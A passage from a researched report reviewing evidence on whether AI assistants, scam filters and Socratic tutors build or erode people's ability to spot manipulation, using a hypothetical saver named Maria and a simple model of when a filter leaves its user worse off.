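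Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, changed less. Compared with week 0, it was 3.4 points higher in week 2 and 6.8 points lower in week 4, and neither difference was statistically significant. Rani and colleagues conclude that people partly recovered between sessions. They suggest that some of the end-of-session drop came from short-term dependence or mental fatigue right after using the chatbot, which would make it a drop in effort rather than a loss of skill. But the 95 percent confidence interval for the week 4 difference runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so accuracy may have fallen as much at the start of the last session as at the end.

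Tiredness alone can't explain the fall, because the new items came last in week 0 too. But boredom could have grown between sessions, and the last session's fakes may have been harder. The researchers spread only 49 items over the three sessions, and each person judged just four new ones at a time.

Participants' comments suggest some misplaced confidence. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 participants as doubting the chatbot at first and trusting it more by the end. One of them complained in week 0 that it cited no sources, and in week 4 said it had taught them to cross-check stories against credible sources. But the fall in accuracy is an average over all 67, so it doesn't show that these 18 got worse. The grouping is also loose, since the researchers quote the same participant as an example of both growing skepticism and growing dependence.

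In an exploratory analysis, the researchers used a language model to sort the chatbot's behavior in each conversation into 21 types, then checked which types correlated with accuracy on fake items. Where the chatbot asked guiding questions, people did slightly worse with its help (a correlation of −0.18, which could be due to chance) and better alone afterward (0.29). A Socratic assistant should produce this pattern, but the evidence for it here is weak, because with 21 types and several measures of accuracy, a few correlations of this size would appear by chance.

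Guiding questions also had a stronger correlation (0.46) with accuracy before any help. Rani and colleagues see this as a possible sign of learning over the weeks, but the correlation would also appear if the chatbot asked more guiding questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes. Asking people how confident they were, however, correlated with worse results when they later worked alone (−0.42).

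### Experienced doctors after AI

The best-known evidence that AI makes experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done in the three months after. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

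The study included no clinics that went without the software, and the clinics' workload also changed. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics then took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and there was no record of how long the doctors spent looking. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but this adjustment does not account for the heavier workload.

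*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes published criticism of the study, including that two other measures did not fall significantly. This criticism is only partly convincing, because the number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth is similar to the main result and narrowly missed statistical significance. But the number of advanced adenomas, which matter more for cancer, did not change.

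A stronger reason for doubt is that doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, no better than the 28.4 percent they had found before it was introduced. Their own detection may have dropped so far that the software only partly made up for it. Alternatively, busier clinics or different patients may have lowered detection whether or not the software was on.

A larger trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

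| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterward than before. For the experienced doctors, the data were roughly consistent with anything from a 5-point fall to a 2-point rise, so a modest loss is still possible. The software had not improved their results, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the months-long study, which could have hidden a loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

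Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference between the two studies. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the Polish result was real, doctors may recover once they stop using AI altogether. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Kudo, Ide and colleagues, describes a Japanese hospital with software in half of its examination rooms, a setup more like that of the Polish clinics. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the software arrived kept finding more of them. This is evidence against a general loss of skill, though three years of extra experience could have hidden one.

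*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill after AI use in only one study, the Polish one. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a better design, in which all teams eventually receive a checking tool, in random order. Researchers could compare teams that have the tool with teams still waiting for it, and a national change such as Poland's would affect both. They would also test people without the tool and track how much practice each team still gets.

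### Programmers who never learned the library

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign AI to people who are just starting to learn. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a tool for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half had at least seven years' experience, but Trio was new to them all. Half of the programmers could use an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

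The AI group scored 50 percent on average and the others 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group did not finish significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Finding errors is the part of programming most like Maria's problem, since she too has to notice what is wrong with something that looks fine. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

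How much people learned varied widely with how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and identified six patterns of use. In three, people kept thinking for themselves, for example by asking only conceptual questions or by asking for explanations, and average scores were 65 percent or higher. In the other three, average scores were below 40 percent. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn from the start.

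Other studies of beginners have produced conflicting results. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had practiced with an AI code generator did about as well without it as those who had practiced alone, both right away and a week later. A working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, which Trattner describes, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores were higher and their closed-book exam scores were lower. Students were not randomly assigned to use AI, so this result depends on assumptions about when and why they adopted it.

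### A quarter of an hour of answers

People can also do worse without AI after using it briefly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In one, people solved fraction problems, some with a chatbot that had been given the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. Those who had used it solved 57 percent of these problems and skipped 20 percent, while the control group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

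That experiment exaggerated the effect. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could pass the check by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group. A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the chatbot appeared. The gap shrank, with the AI group solving 71 percent of the problems and the control group 77 percent, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. People who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65 percent, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. As with the programmers, people chose how to use the chatbot.

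Adults do not forget fractions in 15 minutes, so lower effort is a better explanation for most of the gap, along with the practice that the control group got and the AI group missed. Participants had little reason to try hard, because their pay did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues worry that these effects could build up with daily use, but they tested people right after removing the chatbot, so they can't say whether even the first effect would last until the next day.

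Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, paid people for correct answers and found a smaller negative effect. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles alone, then with or without the option of buying hints, then alone again. In the last round, accuracy did not differ between the groups, but people who had been able to buy hints cheaply took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had hints. The number of hints people bought did not predict how much they improved, after accounting for how long they worked on each puzzle before asking for help. People who worked longer before asking improved more, although more motivated people may both work longer and learn more.

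Wu and colleagues also found that scores earned with hints overstated people's ability. When they predicted last-round performance from the middle round, their predictions were too high for people who had bought hints and too low for people who had not. Maria could make the same mistake about herself if she counted the scams she and her warden caught together as evidence of her own judgment.

### How much of this applies to scams and manipulation

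Direct evidence on scams and manipulation is scarce. Trattner reports a related study in which 552 American adults practiced judging ten health claims. Some used an assistant that gave its verdict first, some used one that showed evidence and asked for their judgment first, and some practiced with sources. A median of eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims without an AI verdict. Contrary to what one might expect, the odds of a correct answer were about 21 percent lower among people whose assistant had shown the evidence first, but the difference could be due to chance. The study had no group that skipped the practice, so it can't show whether either assistant left people worse off. Judging a fixed health claim also differs from dealing with a persuader, who can respond.

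Losing skill is probably not the main risk for Maria, because she may have little to lose. The doctors had practiced for decades, whereas most people in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment flagged none of the chatbot's manipulative messages. Still, whatever habits Maria has could fade. Trattner cites a study by Casner and colleagues in which airline pilots' skills deteriorated when seldom practiced, especially mental skills such as navigating and recalling procedures. Asking who earns a commission is a similar mental habit.

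Whether an assistant keeps Maria from learning depends on what she would have learned without it. The programmers without AI learned from error messages, and the people solving fractions saw the correct solution after each mistake. Maria rarely gets such feedback. If the Larkfield Fund does badly, she may blame the market and never find out about the commission. A year of unprotected conversations could therefore teach her little. A warden that explains its warnings might teach her more, but no experiment has yet compared the two.

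A temporary drop in effort has the best experimental support, and it would matter a great deal for someone whose assistant covers only some channels. Maria is more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones, because in the same week she would have help with some messages and none with others. If people relax while an assistant is on and stay relaxed for a while afterward, the harm to her would come during the telephone call. Misplaced confidence would make this worse, as it may have for the staff in Lain and colleagues' phishing trial who said the training page made them feel safe.

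These studies may understate how much a filter erodes skill, because all the participants, even those who relied heavily on AI, still saw the news item, the code or the inside of the bowel and made a judgment about it. A filter that blocks the Larkfield pitch would take away even the small amount of practice that a warden leaves Maria.

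## Whether questions and guided practice build lasting judgment

With a Socratic assistant, Maria still gets the practice that a filter would take away, because she has to work out the answers herself. Socratic questioning means asking people about their evidence and assumptions until they find the weak points in their reasoning. It is a kind of scaffolding, temporary help that lets learners do something they can't yet do alone. Other kinds include giving hints and breaking a problem into steps.

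There are reasons to expect people to keep some skill when the help requires effort from them. People usually remember an answer better when they have worked it out than when they have only read it. They also learn what they misunderstood when they get something wrong, as the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment probably did when their code failed. And a question can leave the hardest part of the task to the learner. If an assistant warns Maria that a deadline is suspicious, she doesn't have to notice it herself, as she would when alone on the telephone.

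This last benefit depends on the question. Asking "How could you check whether the fund closes tonight?" already points her to the deadline. Asking "What would you want to know before moving the money?" leaves her to notice the deadline herself, but she may think of nothing. She also needs feedback, because if she wrongly decides that the deadline is real and nobody corrects her, she has only practiced making that mistake.

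### Questions in place of explanations

The idea that an AI could help people judge arguments by asking questions instead of explaining goes back to *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some saw explanations from an AI that was always right, some saw the same information framed as questions, and some got no feedback. Those who saw questions were best at recognizing flawed statements. In Maria's case, the AI might explain that other savers' choices don't show that the fund suits her, or it might ask whether she should move just because others have.

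People had the questions in front of them while they judged, so the experiment measured how well they judged with help. The questions may only make people slow down, in which case the benefit would end once the questions were taken away.

Later tests have not settled whether questions and guided practice build lasting judgment. In Rani and colleagues' news study, people did somewhat better alone after conversations with more guiding questions, but the evidence was weak. In the health-claims experiment that Trattner describes, an assistant that presented evidence and asked for people's judgment before giving its own showed no advantage a week later.

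*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports a more encouraging result. The system predicts the answer a person would probably give and explains how the AI's reasoning differs from it. People who got these explanations improved their own decision-making more than people who got ordinary ones, and their accuracy when using the AI did not suffer. For Maria, such an explanation might begin with the 9 percent return she is probably focused on and show how fees reduce it. The system asked no questions, so addressing the learner's likely mistake may matter more than withholding the answer.

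### How LFTutor works

*Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LFTutor, a Socratic assistant for a task close to Maria's. LFTutor talks with people who think a text makes sense when it contains a logical fallacy. The texts come from US presidential debates. In one, a speaker argues that a candidate is unfit for office because the candidate's friend was involved in scandals.

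LFTutor follows the philosopher Stephen Toulmin in dividing arguments into a claim, grounds and a warrant. If someone argues that a candidate is unfit because of a friend's scandals, the claim is that the candidate is unfit, and the grounds are the scandals. The warrant is the assumption that connects them, that a friend's scandals reflect on the candidate. Fallacies often go unnoticed in the warrant because speakers seldom state it.

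LFTutor takes four steps before each reply:

1. It checks what the learner disagrees with and compares this with a stored list of earlier disagreements. If the learner is repeating an old argument with the same examples, LFTutor asks for new ones and skips the next two steps.
2. It detects what the learner's argument lacks.
3. It picks one teaching strategy to match. If several would fit, it takes the earliest in a fixed order: explain, ask for evidence, challenge an assumption, refute.
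4. It writes a reply, and a second language model checks that the reply follows the strategy and stays on the subject. If not, LFTutor rewrites it.

With the Larkfield pitch, the second and third steps might go as follows.

| Maria's position | What it lacks | What LFTutor would do |
|---|---|---|
| She asks what is wrong with the pitch | An understanding of the flaw | Explain it |
| The fund is safe | Evidence | Ask what shows that it is safe |
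| The fund is safe because it returned 9 percent | A link between the return and safety | Ask why one good year would make a fund safe |
| The fund is safe because it returned 9 percent, and good years follow good years | Nothing, but the reasoning is wrong | Refute it, perhaps with a fund that did well one year and badly the next |

The fixed order makes the learner build an argument before LFTutor challenges it. LFTutor includes the checks because ordinary language models teach this subject badly. When Shi and colleagues simulated lessons with GPT-4o, the tutor relied on a single strategy in 90 percent of them, usually telling the student to consider the broader context. In 53 percent of lessons, it never explicitly challenged the student.

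Shi and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulated lessons with each of three tutors, using one language model as the student and another as the judge. LFTutor passed an average of 84.5 percent of the judge's checks, compared with 31.2 percent for a model simply told to act as a teacher and 61.5 percent for a model also given a list of mistakes to avoid. Much of the difference came from LFTutor's use of a second model to check replies. In a smaller test without that check, the share of lessons that adequately asked for evidence fell from 96 to 55 percent.

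The evaluation with people was much smaller. Twenty participants each debated with LFTutor and with the model given simple instructions for 5 to 10 rounds, then rated both from 1 to 5. They gave LFTutor 4.15 for helpfulness and the other model 3.35. They liked LFTutor's lessons better, but the study doesn't show that they learned anything, because Shi and colleagues did not test whether participants could recognize a fallacy in a new text, either that day or later.

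### Tutors with and without guardrails

School and university trials offer better evidence on lasting gains, since many of them test students after the AI is gone. In the mathematics experiment described at the start of this report, students with unrestricted GPT-4 later scored 17 percent below those without it. The same experiment, reported by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, also gave some students GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and offered hints instead of answers. GPT Tutor raised practice grades by 127 percent, compared with 48 percent for the unrestricted version. On the later exam, taken without AI, students who had used GPT Tutor avoided most of the drop in scores.

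An AI tutor more than doubled students' grades during practice, but when they worked without it, they did not clearly do better than students who had never had AI, as Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*.

Comparing the two versions also doesn't isolate the effect of withholding answers. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the unrestricted version was correct only 51 percent of the time, and students copied its mistakes. Some of the harm may therefore have come from wrong answers, which today's models would rarely give to high-school problems.

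Oreopoulos and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee, who practiced mathematics on a website for one class period. Half had an AI tutor that avoided giving direct answers. Some students also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on. About a week later, everyone took a short test on topics they had practiced and topics they had not.

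Among students under the three-in-a-row rule, those with the tutor scored about 3 percentage points higher on the first type of question they had practiced, a difference of borderline statistical significance. On the matching question from the topic they had not practiced, the tutor made essentially no difference. McGuire found the same limit when a new attack used arguments his students had not seen refuted. Maria would need the benefit to carry over to unfamiliar situations, since the next seller may not mention a deadline.

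The rule alone added 28.7 percentage points to the share of students who got three answers in a row right, but it did not clearly improve their later scores. Getting several answers right in one sitting was a poor sign of learning, so an assistant could be wrong to decide that Maria was ready because she had spotted three tricks in a row.

### Three trials with different results

Three longer trials reported in 2026 seem to contradict each other. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students in 48 classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half of the classrooms used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons, in a mode that guides students through problems.

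In *One Click Away* (2026), Oreopoulos and Low followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools for two years. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in mathematics practiced on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers.

The third trial involved 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. For *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose which instructors' classes would get a chatbot that drew on course materials.

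| Trial | Effect of the AI, in standard deviations | What the researchers measured | Was the tutor absent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | +0.26 | Tests that an outside organization wrote and gave | Almost certainly, since both groups took the same tests |
| Tennessee | +0.06 to +0.08 over a school year | The district's regular mathematics test | Almost certainly, since the district tested both groups on the same schedule |
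| Maryland | −0.29 in all courses, −0.37 between sections of the same course | Final course grades | Probably not throughout, since grades usually include homework |

A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The Sierra Leone result is the most favorable of the three to guided practice. Questions made up 76 percent of Gemini's messages, and direct solutions made up 2 percent. But the classes with Gemini also had a different kind of lesson, in which teachers set goals and wrote opening prompts, students worked in pairs, and the whole class discussed the work afterward. The other classes had their usual lessons. No classes had the new kind of lesson without AI, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from Gemini's questions.

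In Tennessee, the gains were similar to what earlier research would predict from Khan Academy practice without AI. Students assigned to the program practiced about 30 minutes more a week on the site, which could explain the whole improvement.

The Maryland trial provides little evidence for or against Socratic teaching. The chatbot gave direct answers unless an instructor changed a setting, and as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, only two instructors had it in tutor mode at the end of the term. Only about 15 percent of students with access ever used it. If the whole effect came from those students, their grades would have fallen by almost two standard deviations (0.29 ÷ 0.15), which is hard to believe. Having the chatbot in a course may have affected students who never opened it, or the instructors in the two groups may have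 differed by chance.

Together, the trials suggest that a guided tutor helps when something else gets students to work with it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) supports this. The trial, which had 7,200 students, encouraged instructors to design AI tools for their own classes. Students learned more, as measured by supervised, in-person exams. But the instructors built many different tools, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of questioning.

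### Whether the assistant has to withhold answers

Withholding answers may not be necessary. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it, with or without ordinary AI tools. Students who had used AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without it, and the gain was still there a week later. These students were using AI to understand something new, and a direct explanation can be a good start. A plain explanation of how sales commissions work may teach Maria more than ten questions about who might profit.

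How people use the tool probably matters at least as much as its default behavior. In Chile, researchers emailed university students advice before a final exam on using a course chatbot as a tutor. The suggested prompts had it go through ideas one step at a time, set practice questions and look for mistakes in the student's reasoning. According to J-PAL's *Guiding College Students' AI use Improves Learning*, students who got the emails scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the exam. Unlike the Tennessee students, they could choose when to get questions and when to get an answer.

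Oreopoulos and Low describe another trial that favors questions, in which Wang and colleagues had an AI make suggestions to human tutors while they worked. Those tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, and their students were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic.

None of these trials taught people to resist persuasion. Mathematics students find out whether they were right, which Maria seldom does, and nobody is trying to mislead them. Long-term gains in mathematics show that guided practice can build skill, but they are weak evidence of how much Maria would gain.

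### Questions that lead

Whoever writes the questions decides what the user examines. The question "Who earns a commission if you move your money?" leads Maria to be suspicious, which helps her in this case. The same question about an honest adviser's standard fee could lead her away from a good fund, and she might believe she had reached that conclusion on her own. With a plain warning, she would at least know whose opinion it was.

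Shi and colleagues reasonably count it as a failure if LFTutor changes its position during a debate, since a tutor that gives in to every bad argument teaches nothing. LFTutor held firm in 88 percent of simulated lessons, compared with 9 percent for a model given simple instructions. But for the evaluation with people, they chose two texts that participants had voted logically valid, and LFTutor argued that the texts were flawed. The same firmness would push people away from a sound judgment if LFTutor were wrong about a text.

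The lessons also used only flawed texts, so they could leave students suspicious of arguments in general. To avoid that, LFTutor would also have to discuss sound arguments and be able to agree with them.

Persuaders can ask questions too. The platform's adviser could ask Maria how she would feel next year if she had missed out on the fund and let her talk herself into the transfer.

### Tired users

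Answering questions takes time. In Oreopoulos and colleagues' experiment, the AI tutor added about 1.6 minutes to each practice question in the first exercise. Students in a mathematics class expect to spend that time, but Maria wants to finish a conversation about her savings. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, people who had to answer a question about a suspicious message before continuing did not do reliably better than people with no help.

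Users can also ignore the questions. The Tennessee students had access to Khanmigo in scheduled sessions with a teacher present, and 96 percent sent it at least one message. But the typical student sent it nothing on two-thirds of practice days, and wrote to it in just 17 percent of sessions that included a wrong answer. Only 14.5 percent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, and student use did not detectably change. Oreopoulos and colleagues think Bastani and colleagues' GPT Tutor may have produced no gain for a similar reason, with students losing interest once they realized it wouldn't give them the answers.

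Asking less often creates a different problem. If the assistant asks Maria questions only about messages it suspects, she will soon learn to treat any question as a warning, and she can act on it without answering. For her to keep making the judgment herself, the assistant would also have to ask about honest messages. Most of the messages she receives are honest, so most of her effort would go into messages that didn't need it.

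Separate practice sessions would avoid this, with a mix of honest and manipulative examples and feedback on each. But Maria has no teacher, so she would need some other reason to do them. *What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a university probability course that replaced graded homework with small-group tutorials, where students' performance counted toward their grade. Students in the tutorials learned more than those in the ordinary course, although some students in the ordinary course skipped their optional weekly sections and so spent less time on the material. A bank could give Maria a similar reason by asking her a few questions before any large transfer, but customers might soon learn which answers let the money through.

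## What happens when the filter fails, is evaded or is absent

If Maria skips the practice sessions and relies on a filter, her savings depend on how often manipulative messages still reach her and how well she handles them.

### Four ways past a filter

A filter can misclassify a message, a persuader can design a message to get past it, the filter can stop running, or the message can arrive through a channel the filter doesn't cover. In each case Maria faces the Larkfield pitch without help, but someone is more likely to notice some of these failures than others.

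| Failure | How the pitch reaches Maria | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Missed message | The filter scans the pitch and classes it as honest | Probably nobody, unless a victim complains |
| Evasion | The persuader has adapted the pitch to what the filter lets through | Probably nobody at first, so the same approach can work again |
| Outage | The filter is down when the pitch arrives | The filter's operator, within minutes if it monitors the system |
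| Uncovered channel | A seller telephones, or Maria reads the pitch on a borrowed tablet | Maria, if she remembers that the filter isn't there |

How often a filter misses messages depends heavily on the model inside it. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models on the same 300 conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams. As each conversation unfolded, the model could let it continue, advise the renter to verify something, warn the renter, or stop. The models intervened in anywhere from zero to 96.3 percent of the scams. No model openly endorsed a dangerous request, so even the one that never intervened might have looked safe to someone who checked only for bad advice.

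Some models intervened but warned about the wrong part of the scam, which could backfire on Maria. If she follows a warning to check that the adviser belongs to the platform, she will find that it does, and she may then believe the deadline too. Xu and colleagues also wrote each fraud in obviously suspicious, neutral and reassuring versions. Some models were more sensitive to the wording than others, which would be a weakness against a pitch as friendly as the one Maria received.

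The scammers in that test followed fixed scripts. A real persuader can change its approach when its messages stop getting through, so a catch rate measured on last year's messages is probably too high for this year's. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (2025), which studied a scam-warning system assuming it classified scams perfectly, predicts that scammers will adapt once people use such systems. Designers can respond with a stricter filter, and the paper favors accepting more false alarms to miss fewer scams. Kang and colleagues made the opposite choice with Vigil.

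Outages are easier to detect. On January 24, 2026, Gmail's spam checks failed at high rates for 4 hours and 53 minutes. According to Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026), a temporary error in one component set off enough automatic retries to overwhelm the checking systems. Monitoring alerted engineers within ten minutes. Gmail kept delivering mail but put a banner on affected messages warning that it hadn't scanned them, and Google advised users to be extra diligent.

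If Google had held the mail until the checks worked again, genuine messages such as a bank's fraud alert would also have arrived late. The banner was accurate, but it could appear on both genuine and fraudulent messages, so it couldn't help anyone tell them apart. It also left the checking to people who normally rely on Gmail for it.

Channels the filter doesn't cover may matter most, because it catches nothing there. *Bridging the Protection Gap* (2024) describes two invented AI-enhanced scams. In one, a woman named Janet falls for "Sam", a romantic partner made of AI-generated text, voice and video. In the other, a man named William loses money to a fake technical support service and never learns it was a scam, so he doesn't report it. The paper concludes that existing defenses would be unlikely to protect either of them. Because some victims, like William, don't report scams, an operator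 who counts only reported scams will overestimate how well the filter works.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which requires sensing what is going on. A filter does part of Maria's sensing, so she can lose control of her savings when it fails, even though no AI has taken control of anything.

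### Why the remaining messages are harder to catch

Suppose 10 of every 100 messages to Maria are manipulative, and the filter stops 9 of them and no honest ones. She now sees 91 messages, one of which is manipulative. Suspicion helps her much less often than it did, so it is reasonable for her to read less suspiciously. But she will then also read the one manipulative message less carefully.

*Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested whether attacks are harder to spot when they are rare. Participants worked through 300 emails in a simulated office job, and 1, 5 or 20 percent of the emails were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. Sawyer and Hancock call this the "prevalence paradox", meaning that as automation removes more attacks, people become more likely to miss the rest. The evidence is thin because the sample was only 33 students,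 according to the security company Kaspersky. Each person in the 1 percent group saw three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, the result at that rate rests on about 33 attacks in total.

Later results are mixed. Wei (2023), in *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, repeated the test with a larger set of emails, all real, of which 1, 3, 5 or 20 percent were phishing. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of phishing emails they missed or in their ability to tell phishing from legitimate email. Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, found in one of three experiments that people were worse at telling the two apart when phishing was rare. In all three, people detected phishing at close to chance and were overconfident. If people do that badly when phishing is common, making it rarer can't worsen their performance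 much.

The effect is better established in visual search. In a simulated airport screening task, people missed considerably more weapons when 2 percent of bags contained one than when half did. But *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) showed that rarity can also have the opposite effect. Participants judged whether colored dots were blue as the share of blue dots fell from half to a tenth. They became less willing to call a borderline dot blue when they learned after each answer whether they were right, and the same people became more willing without that feedback.

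By analogy, if Maria never found out whether she was right, rare manipulation might make her too suspicious of honest messages. But her bank will tell her if she ignores a genuine alert, while nobody will tell her about a hidden commission. This lopsided feedback should instead push her toward letting doubtful messages pass, although nobody has tested this with persuasive messages.

A filter can also make what it misses look approved. In *User Context*, Greene, Steves and colleagues (2018) surveyed staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after three simulated phishing emails. One person who had clicked wrote, "I thought NIST security system can filter phishing emails." Another got almost no spam and took this as a sign that NIST was "very pro-active in stopping them before we get them." People who hadn't clicked often wrote that some phishing would always get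 through.

This fits the idea that a good filter lowers people's guard, but the evidence is only a few comments. Only 22 survey replies came from people who had clicked, and someone who has just failed a test has a reason to blame the security system. In a clearer example of borrowed credibility from the same study, one email seemed to come from a NIST address, and several people who opened its attachment gave the address as a reason for trusting it. Several who didn't open it had looked up the sender in the staff directory and found no such person.

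Psychologists call the tendency to check an automated system too seldom "automation complacency." Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that it appears when other tasks compete for people's attention. Most people read messages under these conditions. In an interview published by the DeGroote School of Business, a researcher reported that multitasking makes people miss the warning signs in phishing emails.

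*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarizes research in which people were more likely to become complacent with highly reliable systems, particularly ones that didn't explain their behavior. In one experiment it describes, people noticed more failures when the system was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the whole task by hand. A designer therefore couldn't keep Maria fully alert by giving her a less reliable filter.

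*Understanding Is Key*, a field study of railway signalers, only partly reproduced the laboratory findings. How often signalers intervened was linked more to their understanding of the automation than to its reliability, and those who understood it better intervened less. Checking less is harmless if Maria knows when her filter is likely to fail, but dangerous if she is wrong about that.

Signalers can also watch what their system does, whereas a filter hides what it removes. A visible assistant might make people more careful. Wachowiak and colleagues don't know whether their warden worked through its advice, through its alerts or merely by being there. If its presence alone put people on guard, replacing it with a silent filter would remove that benefit.

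### When a filter leaves its user worse off

A simple model shows how these effects trade off against the messages a filter stops. Let u be the share of manipulative messages that Maria catches on her own. Let d be the fall in that share once she has a filter, a the share of attacks that come through channels the filter covers, and c the share of those that it stops. Her loss is the share of all attacks that succeed:

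- Loss without the filter = 1 − u
- Loss with the filter = (1 − ac)(1 − u + d)

The filter stops a share ac of all attacks, where c is the share it covers, and Maria misses 1 − u + d of the rest. Suppose she catches 60 percent unaided (u = 0.6), the filter stops 90 percent of the attacks it covers (a = 0.9), and having it lowers her catch rate by 15 percentage points (d = 0.15).

| Attacks the filter covers | Attacks that reach Maria | Share of those she misses | Loss |
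|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 28% | 55% | 0.154 |
| 30% | 73% | 55% | 0.40 |
| 20% | 82% | 55% | 0.451 |

The filter helps whenever ac is greater than d ÷ (1 − u + d), which in this example means it must cover more than about 30 percent of attacks. At 80 percent coverage, Maria would be better off with the filter even if she lost all her skill, because only 28 percent of attacks would reach her. At 20 percent coverage, losing 9 points of her catch rate would leave her worse off than having no filter.

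The value of d is only an illustration. Studies of lost skill have had conflicting results, as the colonoscopy trials did, and d also has to include complacency, the effect of rarity and any temporary drop in effort. Her starting skill matters too, because someone who catches few manipulative messages has less to lose by relying on a filter. In Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment, people without help followed steered advice 71.7 percent of the time, which suggests a u closer to 0.3 than 0.6. With u at 0.3 and the same d, the loss at 20 percent coverage is 0.697 with the filter and 0.70 without it.

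The filter can also reduce its own coverage. If it works well on Maria's email and chat, sellers have a reason to telephone her instead. If coverage fell from 80 to 20 percent, a filter that had prevented more than half of her losses would add to them, and sellers might switch to the phone faster than her skill recovered.

### If the filter and the user miss the same messages

The formula assumes that the filter's errors and Maria's are independent, so that she is as likely to catch a message the filter missed as any other, but they may not be. If both rely on suspicious wording, a politely worded fraud will get past both, and the formula overstates the filter's benefit. If the filter checks what she can't see, such as where a link leads, while she knows what she asked for, they will tend to miss different messages, and the formula understates the benefit.

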